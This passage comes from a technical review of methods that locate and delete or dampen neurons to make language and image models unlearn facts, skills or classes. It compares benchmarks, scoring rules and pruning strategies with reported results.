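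In another test, they tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of about four knowledge neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The model stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. With random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. This is weaker evidence about where the model stores a fact, because the edit adds new content. Chang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' argument that success at editing a fact is uncorrelated with success at locating it.

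### Planted facts with known locations

To test localization directly, Chang and colleagues planted information in selected neurons. Their INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of a model's feed-forward output vectors and trained only these until the model had memorised the sentence. A method then had to find the selected neurons, and its recall is the percentage it found.

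They compared five methods:

- **Activations** multiplies a neuron's absolute activation by the length of its output vector and averages over the tokens.
- **Integrated gradients** is the layer-wide version of Dai and colleagues' score.
- **Zero-out** deletes each neuron in turn and records the increase in loss.
- **Slimming** multiplies each activation by a trainable number between 0 and 1. It trains these numbers, but not the model, to reproduce the text with as few neurons as possible.
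- **Hard Concrete** is a similar learned mask that pushes the numbers towards exactly 0 or 1.

The table shows recall in Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, when each method could select as many neurons as Chang and colleagues had planted. They did not run zero-out on this model.

| Method | 1% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Hard Concrete | 36.8 | 46.4 |
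| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All the methods did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best. Integrated gradients beat activations when the information was spread over 1% of neurons, but activations did better when it was concentrated in 0.1%. The same reversal occurred in Pythia-2.8B but not in the two GPT-2 models.

The activation method in this benchmark scored neurons using only the forget set, whereas selective pruning also uses the retain set for contrast. The other four methods had no such contrast either, so the benchmark doesn't show how a differential score would have performed.

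The test may also be unfair to activation scores. Planting changes a neuron's output vector but not its input vector, so its activation changes only through changes in earlier layers. A chosen neuron that is inactive throughout the sentence cannot help reproduce it, however much its output vector changes. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen weights may not contribute.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark on the same idea. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people while continuing to train them on general text. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

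Leading unlearning methods changed the models' answers as intended but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true locations, it erased the information well and resisted these attacks. This is good evidence that precise localization would help if methods could achieve it. However, the benchmark scatters each group over individual weights, so a typical neuron, with its thousands of weights, contains some from every group. Deleting whole neurons therefore cannot be precise on this benchmark, even if it would be precise in a model that had learned its facts normally.

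### Deleting memorised text

Chang and colleagues' second benchmark, DEL, uses text that models had memorised during ordinary training. It has 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, mostly texts such as famous quotations, lists and poems. Each model could reproduce its passages almost word for word when given the start. The researchers deleted the neurons that a method selected for one passage, then measured accuracy on that passage and on the other memorised ones.

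The table shows how deleting 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest changed accuracy, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for the target passage and the second is for the other passages.

| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 / −4.8 | −53.2 / −10.5 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 / −6.4 | −45.1 / −7.0 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
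| Zero-out | −46.1 / −4.8 | −25.9 / −2.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 / −3.4 | −30.3 / −2.1 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 / −4.7 | −25.5 / −6.1 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

Forget-only activation was the worst of the five methods at erasing the target in all three models. It also did more damage to the other passages than integrated gradients did. In Pythia-6.9B, it removed 3.3 points of accuracy on the target for each point lost elsewhere, compared with 6.6 for integrated gradients.

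By the same measure, Hard Concrete scored only 3.9, but it had erased far more of the target. Comparing methods at similar levels of forgetting is fairer. Deleting 0.1% of neurons by Hard Concrete in Pythia-6.9B lowered performance by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 elsewhere, a ratio of 7.7. This made Hard Concrete slightly more selective than integrated gradients at 0.5%, though it erased a little less of the target. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients were clearly more selective in the same comparison.

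Zero-out measures exactly how deleting each neuron individually affects the model's answer, yet it never erased the most. This is further evidence that the effect of deleting several neurons together isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Learned masks have an advantage because they evaluate neurons jointly.

No method isolated single passages. Deleting the neurons for one postal address often damaged other addresses, with similar damage among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the models use shared neurons for related texts. Shared neurons would help when removing a skill or subject, because the aim is to affect all the related texts.

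### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. They applied Dai and colleagues' search to a point of grammar, the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". In BERT, the search led to two neurons. One appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that". Neither appeared in the results for the opposite grammatical number.

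Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

The effects were also too small to change many answers. In their test with the largest drop, BERT preferred the correct word in 100% of cases before the edit and 94.8% after it. They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits to knowledge neurons changed the model's answer to factual questions in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

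Two further tests used ROME, a different method that changes a fact by rewriting a feed-forward weight matrix. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, but the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". These results show that rewording the question is too weak a test, though they don't show how zeroing neurons would perform. An unlearning test should also reverse the fact and replace its key terms with synonyms.

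The low rate of changed answers matters more for selective pruning than whether the neurons hold "knowledge" in a philosophical sense. However, Niu and colleagues edited only a handful of neurons, while selective pruning deletes hundreds or thousands.

No one seems to have replied directly to the criticism. Dai and colleagues had themselves called it an open question whether a model can use its stored knowledge in a general way, such as for reasoning. Other researchers have continued to use knowledge neurons. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses their activity to measure whether a model is recalling a fact. It assumes that the same neurons express the fact in every context, which Niu and colleagues' results make doubtful.

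*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more damaging result from repeating Dai and colleagues' attribution on 20 prompts, in one layer of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Several of the same neurons ranked among the top 20 for nearly all the prompts, even though the answers were as different as Paris and Jupiter. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. According to the paper, these neurons promote common function words and control how information flows, while the facts arrive through attention.

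This result is surprising because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score under Dai and colleagues' formula lowers the probability. The neurons may interact strongly, or the ranking may have included large negative scores. The paper leaves open whether its explanation also applies to BERT, which reads text in both directions.

Redundancy is another reason to doubt that a short list of neurons contains everything the model needs. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examined neurons that predict whether a model will answer wrongly. In Gemma 3 4B, a simple classifier selected 22 neurons across three datasets, and 19 of them correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced noticeably different lists.

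Zeroing nine of the neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons. Neurons can thus predict a behaviour well even though many others carry nearly the same signal.

### Combining contrast with attribution

Activation differences and attribution have complementary weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) does this in MiniGPT-4, a model that describes images. It compares a photograph of an object, such as a bear, with a copy in which the bear is painted out. The first stage keeps neurons whose activation is sufficiently higher on the original. The second keeps those with a high enough product of activation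 and gradient for the word "bear". The two images are much more closely matched than a forget set and a general retain set, because almost everything except the object stays the same.

They then added noise to the selected neurons and checked whether the captions still named the object. The first column below is the share of captions that no longer named the target object, and the second is the share of captions for pictures of other objects that still named those objects.

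| Method | Target suppressed | Others retained |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filtering | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Earlier gradient method | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Earlier method using activations and weights | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The combination had nearly the best score in both columns, while each earlier method did badly in one. However, Sato and Takagi set the thresholds by hand for each object. The noise was also very large, with standard deviations of 40 to 120, whereas an activation difference of about 1 or 2 was enough to select a neuron. The experiment shows that adding this much noise to these neurons disrupts the object's name. Zeroing them is a much smaller change and might have less effect.

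*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) uses attribution to choose which parts of a model to fine-tune. It scores neurons by integrated gradients on the forget set, then trains the selected neurons and the attention layers to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. Its "neurons" are the coordinates of each feed-forward layer's output, not the hidden units that selective pruning deletes.

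On two benchmarks, the method selected 0.6% and 1.4% of units in LLaMA2-7B, but 90% and 70% in OLMo-1B. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, restricting training to the selected units in LLaMA2-7B raised exact answers on retained material from 72% to 78%. It also left 20% of the answers it was meant to remove intact, instead of 10%, so part of the gain came from forgetting less. In OLMo-1B, the share left intact fell from 23% to 10%, but a selection that includes 90% of units can hardly count as localization. Agarwal and colleagues report no comparison with randomly selected units.

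They also tried leaving out units that were important on the retain set. Including them worked slightly better, which seems to conflict with the reasoning behind differential scores. But this result may not carry over to pruning, because fine-tuning can adjust a shared unit while preserving its other uses, whereas deleting the unit removes them all.

### Whether locations stay valid during training

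Methods such as SIMU also depend on the selected parts staying the right ones as training changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with whole weight matrices in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. As they fine-tuned the models on tasks such as arithmetic, the set of attention matrices that mattered for a task changed considerably, while the set of feed-forward matrices changed less. On arithmetic, training only the matrices located beforehand gave no substantial advantage over training the same number of random ones.

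Selective Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Language Models also includes two unlearning tests. The forgetting score is one minus accuracy on the unwanted task, and the retention score is accuracy on general science questions.

| Task to forget | Parts trained | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Hazardous biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
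| Repeating earlier patterns | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Repeating earlier patterns | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Repeating earlier patterns | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Localization helped a little with biology, which depends mainly on feed-forward layers, and hardly at all with the pattern task, which depends on attention. Much of the improvement in forgetting came simply from training fewer matrices. Chen and colleagues conclude that localization appears effective mainly because researchers test it on factual knowledge, whose location changes slowly.

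Pruning avoids this problem because deleting a neuron takes effect immediately. The scores only have to identify neurons that matter in the current model, and recalculating them after each pruning step keeps them up to date.

### Compute

The scores differ enormously in cost. Chang and colleagues timed each method on one memorised passage in Pythia-6.9B, with a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation, using a single RTX A6000 graphics card:

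| Method | Time per passage |
|---|---|
| Activations | about 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | about 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | about 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients | about 43 minutes |
| Zero-out | about 8.5 hours |

Scoring neurons by their activations takes only one run of the model. Zero-out takes a separate run for every neuron, and integrated gradients take 20 gradient calculations for each layer and each predicted token. Integrated gradients are practical for a few facts in a small model. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact in BERT. But Pochinkov and Schoots used 100,000 token predictions to score neurons by activations, and at the speed that Chang and colleagues measured, integrated gradients would take about two months on a sample of that size.

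Using fewer steps would reduce the computation, and Agarwal and colleagues found that three or five were enough for their purpose. Another option is to shortlist neurons by differential activation and test only those by deletion. For a shortlist of 1,000 neurons in Pythia-6.9B, this would take about a minute per passage, but it would still miss neurons that matter only in combination.

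## Zeroing, dampening and adjusting the selected neurons

After ranking the neurons, Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest-ranked ones. Other researchers shrink these neurons' weights, or leave the weights as they are and change the activations while the model runs.

### Deleting neurons in rounds

Pochinkov and Schoots delete an attention neuron by zeroing its row of the value matrix, its bias entry and its column of the output matrix. They delete a feed-forward neuron in the same way, by zeroing its input weights, bias and output weights. The matrices keep their shape, so the edited model runs in the same software as before.

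Each round of the main experiments deletes 2% of the original number of neurons and then rescores the pruned model. A deleted neuron has zero activation on all text, so its ratio score becomes 0/(0 + ε) = 0 and it drops to the bottom of the next ranking.

Pochinkov and Schoots ran all 50 rounds, until no neurons of the chosen type remained, because they wanted to plot the full course of the damage. Anyone who wants a usable model has to stop much earlier. They suggest stopping when accuracy on the retain set has fallen by a fixed amount, which limits the loss of capability and accepts however much forgetting has occurred by then. The alternative is to stop when accuracy on the forget set has fallen far enough, however much capability is lost. In their work on toxicity, they deleted attention neurons from GPT2-Large in steps of 0.5% until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, which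 took 13 steps. LLaMA 2 collapsed suddenly at the second step, which is a reason to keep the steps small and to save a copy of the model before each one.

### Takeover by other components

Pochinkov and Schoots rescore partly to catch other components that take over a deleted neuron's function, an effect that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Hydra Effect*. McGrath and colleagues gave a language model with seven billion parameters prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how strongly each remaining layer pushed the model towards its original answer.

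In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 push much harder towards the answer. Some feed-forward layers, which normally push against the leading answer, also compensated by pushing less once the attention layer's support for it had gone. The compensation was only partial, so replacing a layer still weakened the answer on average. It arose even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups.

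These experiments disabled whole layers, a much cruder intervention than deleting neurons. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect when single attention heads were removed, on ordinary training text and in models of several families and sizes. The repair was again incomplete, and its strength varied a lot. Neither study removed individual feed-forward neurons, so the argument that other parts of a model take over from deleted neurons is by analogy.

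A more recent finding suggests that some compensation needs no backup. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, and to cancel more when the previous layer had added more. If a deletion shrinks a layer's contribution, the next layer may therefore cancel less, which would offset part of the deletion's effect. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, and the seven families did not include OPT, Galactica or Pythia.

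Recalculating the scores after pruning can detect only some of the neurons that take over the role of deleted ones. Deleting a feed-forward neuron changes activations in later layers but not in its own layer or earlier ones, so if a researcher prunes only feed-forward neurons, the scores in the first layer never change. In later layers, a neuron's score rises if it becomes more active on code after the deletion. But a neuron that already supplied the same information as the deleted one may keep the same activation and score, even though the model now depends on it.

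The measured benefit of rescoring is small. On OPT-1.3B, Pochinkov and Schoots compared deletion in rounds with deleting the top 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of the original ranking in a single step. Single-step deletion was slightly better at first, but the gap was close to the statistical error. The late rise in its accuracy on code, mentioned earlier, may occur because the original scores describe the intact model, which by then is very different from the pruned one. They preferred rounds overall, but their results give little reason to rescore repeatedly when the edit is small.

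### Choosing a replacement value

Deletion fixes a neuron's activation at zero, but a researcher could fix it at any constant c. If the neuron has mean activation ā and output vector v, the average squared change in its layer's output is

[I_std² + (ā − c)²] · ‖v‖²

Setting the neuron to any constant removes all the information it supplied, which accounts for the first term. The second term is a shift that depends on c and vanishes when c = ā. For a feed-forward neuron that is usually inactive, ā is close to zero, so setting c to 0 or to ā makes little difference. For an attention neuron whose activation stays near 2, zeroing shifts the layer's output by about −2v at every token.

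Pochinkov and Schoots therefore tried replacing each selected neuron's activation with its mean on the retain set, by adding the corresponding constant vector to the layer's output bias. This did not work well in early tests on attention neurons, so they kept zero as the replacement value.

The mean can be a poor choice for the same reason as zero. The two-peaked neuron described earlier has a mean of 0 on general text, so setting it to its mean would be the same as zeroing it. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value instead. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and fix the neuron at the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reasoned that fixing a neuron far from its usual resting value adds noise to the residual stream, on top of the information lost.

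They tested this by fixing random attention neurons in four models. The table shows top-1 accuracy (%) with half of the attention neurons fixed. For the vision transformer, this is image classification accuracy. In the last row, each neuron instead takes its activation from a random input, and the ranges cover different kinds of random text.

| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | Vision transformer |
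|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Random input | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Fixing neurons at the peak worked best in the two language models, but by only a few points. In OPT-1.3B, it gave the lowest loss at this level (2.93, against 3.09 for the mean and 3.19 for zero). In the vision transformer, the differences were within the error. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons fixed, the order reversed, and zero gave 11.2% accuracy against 6.4% for the peak.

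Pochinkov and colleagues chose the neurons at random and measured only general performance, so their results don't show which value is best for unlearning. Choosing a better value would probably help only a little in an edit that touches a few percent of neurons, since the activations of most attention neurons centre on zero. Their distinction between lost information and added noise still matters for interpreting unlearning results, because when accuracy on code falls after zeroing, some of the fall may come from the shift in the residual stream. Repeating the edit with the mean and the peak would help separate the effect of this shift from that of the lost information, because all three values remove the same information but cause different shifts.

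### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Instead of removing a neuron, one can weaken it, or weaken only some of its weights. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, do the latter in image classifiers. For each weight θ_i and dataset S, they compute an importance

F_i(S) = average over S of (∂ log p(correct label) / ∂θ_i)²

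This is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and it is large when small changes to the weight strongly affect the model's predictions. Let D be the whole training set and D_f the forget set. The method edits a weight only if

F_i(D_f) > α · F_i(D)

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λ · F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1)

The constant α sets how specialised a weight must be before the method touches it, and λ sets how much of it survives.

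Foster and colleagues developed this rule from plain zeroing, which treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one a hundred times more important to the forget set. They argue that this makes α hard to choose, since a low threshold damages the retained classes and a high one leaves too much of the forgotten class. Scaling is meant to ease this trade-off by weakening borderline weights less.

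With the constants they used, however, dampening comes close to zeroing. Every selected weight has an importance ratio above α, so its β is below λ/α. For most of their tests with a residual network, α was 10 and λ was 1, so a weight with a ratio of 9.9 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90% of its value. For face recognition, they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, so every selected weight kept less than 0.2% of its value. They compared the method with other unlearning methods, but not with zeroing the same weights, so the results don't show that the scaling itself helps.

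The rule measures importance on the whole training set rather than on a retain set. This value, F_i(D), stays the same for every deletion request, so Foster and colleagues can compute it once, store it and discard the training data. They reason that importance is nearly equal on the two sets when the forget set is small.

The substitution also limits the ratio to at most 1/p, where p is the forget set's share of D, because F_i(D) is at least p · F_i(D_f). If the forget set is one of 10, 20 or 100 equally large classes, the maximum ratio is 10, 20 or 100, respectively. This helps explain why the best thresholds Muizz and colleagues found for datasets with these numbers of classes differed so much (8, 15 and 50). For a skill that makes up a tenth of the reference text, any α of 10 or more would select nothing.

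To remove the class "rocket" from a network with 100 classes, the method changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. An older method by Golatkar and colleagues, which adds noise to all the weights according to their relative importance, left only 1.2% accuracy on the other classes. Selecting a small set of weights was therefore a large improvement. (Pochinkov and Schoots later included dampening in their own comparison on image classes.)

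The same settings failed when Foster and colleagues used them to remove the class "baby" from the same kind of network, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.4% to 44.1%. When they raised α from 10 to 20, accuracy fell only to 73.0%, and the network still forgot the class completely.

### A version without labels

Computing F_i requires the correct label of every forget example. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced it with

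Ω_i(S) = average over S of |∂ ‖f(x)‖² / ∂θ_i|

where f(x) is the network's output vector for the image x. This measures how sensitive the size of the output is to the weight, whether or not the output is correct. The selection rule and the scaling formula stay the same.

The results were about as good as with labels. In one test on a vision transformer, the original method left 36.9% accuracy on the class "lamp", and the version without labels left none. Foster and colleagues also varied α for the class "rocket", with λ = 1:

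| α | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on "rocket" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Any value from 5 to 25 worked well here, but the method failed badly below or above that range. Its main advantage, not needing labels, is smaller for language models than for image classifiers, because any text supplies the next token as the label. The method also still needs gradients, which selective pruning does not.

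### Shrinking whole units in rounds

UnAct, a method from Muizz and colleagues, repeatedly shrinks the highest-scoring units and needs neither gradients nor retained data. Each round multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights of a fixed percentage of the units in the chosen layers by a factor γ between 0 and 1. In an ordinary ReLU layer, scaling a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights by γ scales its contribution by γ². With γ = 0.5, one round would leave a quarter of the contribution and two rounds would leave a sixteenth.

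Rescoring has a different purpose in UnAct than in selective pruning. A unit that UnAct has just weakened usually scores lower in the next round, so later rounds mostly reach units that earlier rounds missed. The number of rounds, at most 20, therefore controls how many units the edit reaches, and γ controls how much it weakens each one. If each round selects 2% of units, five rounds can affect at most 10% of them.

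A fixed percentage also limits the damage when there is little forget data. Muizz and colleagues compared each edited network with one retrained without the unwanted class. They added the gap in accuracy on that class to the gap on the remaining classes. The table shows the average result in percentage points for a residual network with ten classes.

| Method | All images of the class | Five images |
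|---|---|---|
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Dampening without labels | 0.11 | 67.07 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.29 | 89.85 |

With only five images, the estimated forget importance of each weight is noisy, and many weights probably exceed the threshold by chance. Selecting a fixed percentage of units avoids this problem, because noise doesn't change how many are selected. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the dampening methods, which kept the constants chosen for the whole class. But even when Muizz and colleagues chose the best α for five images, Selective Synaptic Dampening had a gap of 87.5 points.

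UnAct did less well at removing five classes one after another. On a dataset with 20 classes, its accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 70.1%, compared with 85.7% for Selective Synaptic Dampening. However, Selective Synaptic Dampening was less effective at forgetting the target classes, and its accuracy on them was above 50% by the fifth request.

These scores are weak evidence of removal. Muizz and colleagues got a gap of 0.09 just by zeroing the network's final score for the unwanted class, which leaves everything inside the network intact. After every method, a simple linear classifier could still identify the supposedly forgotten class from the last hidden layer. They accept that UnAct suppresses a class without erasing it. They tested it only on image classifiers, so its stability with little data may not carry over to a skill such as coding, which is hard to represent with five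 examples.

### Neuron Adjust

Because many neurons have several uses, Li and colleagues look for alternatives to deleting them. The first, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the unwanted skill. It adjusts the input to the activation function σ, and in gated models it adjusts the input to the gate.

For each selected neuron, Li and colleagues fit one normal distribution to its values on the retain set, with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and another to its values on the forget set, with μ_f and σ_f. Whenever the running model computes a value x for the neuron, the method finds the density of x under each distribution, p_r and p_f. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, x stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_r + p_f), the method replaces x with

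x′ = 2μ_r − [μ_r + σ_r · (x − μ_f)/σ_f]

The expression in square brackets moves x to the corresponding place in the retain distribution. Subtracting the result from 2μ_r reflects it across the retain mean. Li and colleagues describe this as an adaptive penalty.

Suppose the retain mean is 0, the forget mean is 3, both standard deviations are 1 and x is 3.5. The density at x is about 0.0009 under the retain distribution and 0.352 under the forget distribution, so the method changes x with probability 0.998. Since x is half a standard deviation above the forget mean, the method maps it to 0.5, the corresponding point in the retain distribution, and then reflects it to −0.5. This changes the neuron's gate after the Swish function from 3.40 to −0.19.

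The change is much milder for borderline values. A value of 1.6 is only slightly more likely under the forget distribution, so the method changes it with probability 0.57, and only to 1.4.

Values that differ on the forget set usually still differ after Neuron Adjust, though in the opposite order, whereas a constant would remove the differences. The neuron still supplies information about the text, but in a form that makes later layers compute the wrong result. Neuron Adjust should do little damage to other uses of the neuron if their values resemble those on the retain set. If a third skill's values lie near the forget mean, it damages that skill as much as the unwanted one.

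Li and colleagues adjusted the 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons with the largest difference in means, in four models from Gemma-2B to Llama-3-70B. The target skills were Python programming and school mathematics. Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting with little effect on MMLU, the general exam, although programming ability fell slightly when it was the skill to be kept. Selective pruning, the baseline, broke the model when they tried to remove programming while keeping mathematics. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which favours a method that makes random choices.

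Removing languages from Llama-3-8B was harder. The method worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also considerably reduced performance in at least one other language.

### Key Space Detection

The second alternative from Li and colleagues considers all the neurons in a layer together. They run the model on questions that call for the unwanted skill and record the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each neuron's activation a_i. These define a box with one dimension per neuron. At each step of generation, Key Space Detection checks whether

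|a_i − μ_i| < α · σ_i for every neuron i

If so, the program stops the model and returns a message that the query is not valid. Otherwise, the model continues exactly as before.

In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the mathematics questions. With α between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and no programming questions, and above 20 it began to include some programming questions. These limits are very wide. If the activations of the layer's 14,336 neurons followed normal distributions, α = 5 would already enclose about 99% of the questions, so some activations must lie far into the tails.

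For most tasks, Li and colleagues' method cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%, relative to the original scores. It also protected other languages better than Neuron Adjust did. The method can block several skills by adding a box for each one.

These are good results for a filter, but they don't show that the model has lost a skill. The method recognises a kind of question and refuses to answer it. A single neuron outside its limits is enough to let a question through, so an unusually worded request might get past the filter. The tests provide little evidence about this. For programming, Li and colleagues added a benchmark with 35 times as many test cases, but the extra cases check the programs a model writes, not whether the filter recognises a reworded request.

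### Edits in the weights and rules at run time

Deletion, mean replacement, dampening and UnAct all change the stored weights, so someone who receives only the edited file would need further training or another source for the lost values to recover the skill. Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection leave the stored weights unchanged. Li and colleagues describe them as plug-in modules, which run alongside the model and take less than 15 minutes to set up for Llama-3-8B on one graphics card. Anyone who has the weights can recover the full skill immediately by running the model without the module.

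Such a rule can still be useful to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, where users can't switch it off. The company can also withdraw the rule if it causes problems, or apply it to only some users. If the weights can be downloaded, the rule doesn't stop a user who wants the skill.

Weight edits also differ in how easily the original weights can be recovered. Zeroing erases a neuron's input and output vectors. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by the same factor preserves the direction of both vectors, so someone who can identify the neuron and estimate the factor could undo the edit by division. Selective Synaptic Dampening is harder to reverse this way because it uses a different factor for each weight.

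## Choosing layers and component types to prune

A researcher could delete neurons in both feed-forward layers and attention heads, at many depths. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the two kinds of component separately to see which approach separated code from general text more cleanly.

### Feed-forward against attention neurons

The measure is again the largest gap during pruning between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile. The top-1 figures in the table come from runs of 50 steps, and the top-10 figures from runs of 20. For the top-10 figures, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's ten most probable, and the 50 most common tokens are skipped.

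| Model | Feed-forward, top-1 | Attention, top-1 | Feed-forward, top-10 | Attention, top-10 | Whole heads, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 65.6 | 37.6 | 15.1 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | – | – | – |

Feed-forward neurons were clearly a better pruning target than attention neurons in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, but the two were about equal in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots write that feed-forward pruning was marginally more effective in Pythia. The top-10 figures support this, but in the top-1 figures attention pruning is ahead by 0.4.

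The largest gap may occur when general ability has already suffered badly, so a high figure doesn't guarantee a usable model. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that the result may also depend on the task. In OPT-1.3B, pruning feed-forward neurons alone was slightly more effective than also deleting 0.5% of the attention neurons at each step. Attention neurons can still be the safer choice, since pruning them alone did not cause the sudden collapse of LLaMA 2 described earlier.

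In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5. Their method prunes without retraining, but zeroes individual weights instead of whole neurons. It picks weights that carry more signal when the prompt names an object ("a golf ball on the table") than when it gives only the setting ("a table"). They removed ten kinds of object at once and repeated the experiment with different weight matrices. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the objects, and a score for how well ordinary images matched their captions.

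| Matrix pruned | Objects recognised | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 31.42 |
| Feed-forward, output | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| Feed-forward, input | 7.0% | 27.82 |
| Cross-attention, keys | 38.9% | 29.74 |
| Cross-attention, values | 73.4% | 30.83 |
| Self-attention, keys | 78.4% | 30.72 |
| Self-attention, values | 80.8% | 30.91 |

Most of the attention edits preserved image quality mainly because they removed so little. The keys of the cross-attention layers, which bring in the text prompt, allow a fairer comparison because pruning them reduced image quality nearly as much as pruning the feed-forward output matrix. With the keys pruned, the classifier still recognised 38.9% of the objects. However, feed-forward matrices are usually larger, so pruning the same percentage of every matrix would remove more weights from them.

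### Whole heads and rotated attention neurons

Deleting whole attention heads separated code from general text much less well than deleting single neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots gave each head the mean or median importance of its neurons, and the largest gaps were only 15.1 to 18.9. (OPT and Galactica have identical figures for both heads and feed-forward neurons, which may be a copying error, but Pythia shows the same disadvantage for heads.)

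Averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose a head has 64 neurons, each with an importance of 1 on the retain set. On code, one neuron has an importance of 8 and the other 63 have an importance of 1. The specialised neuron has a ratio of 8, but the head has a ratio of 71/64, or about 1.1, using the mean and exactly 1 using the median. Deleting the head would also remove 63 neurons that are no more active on code than on other text.

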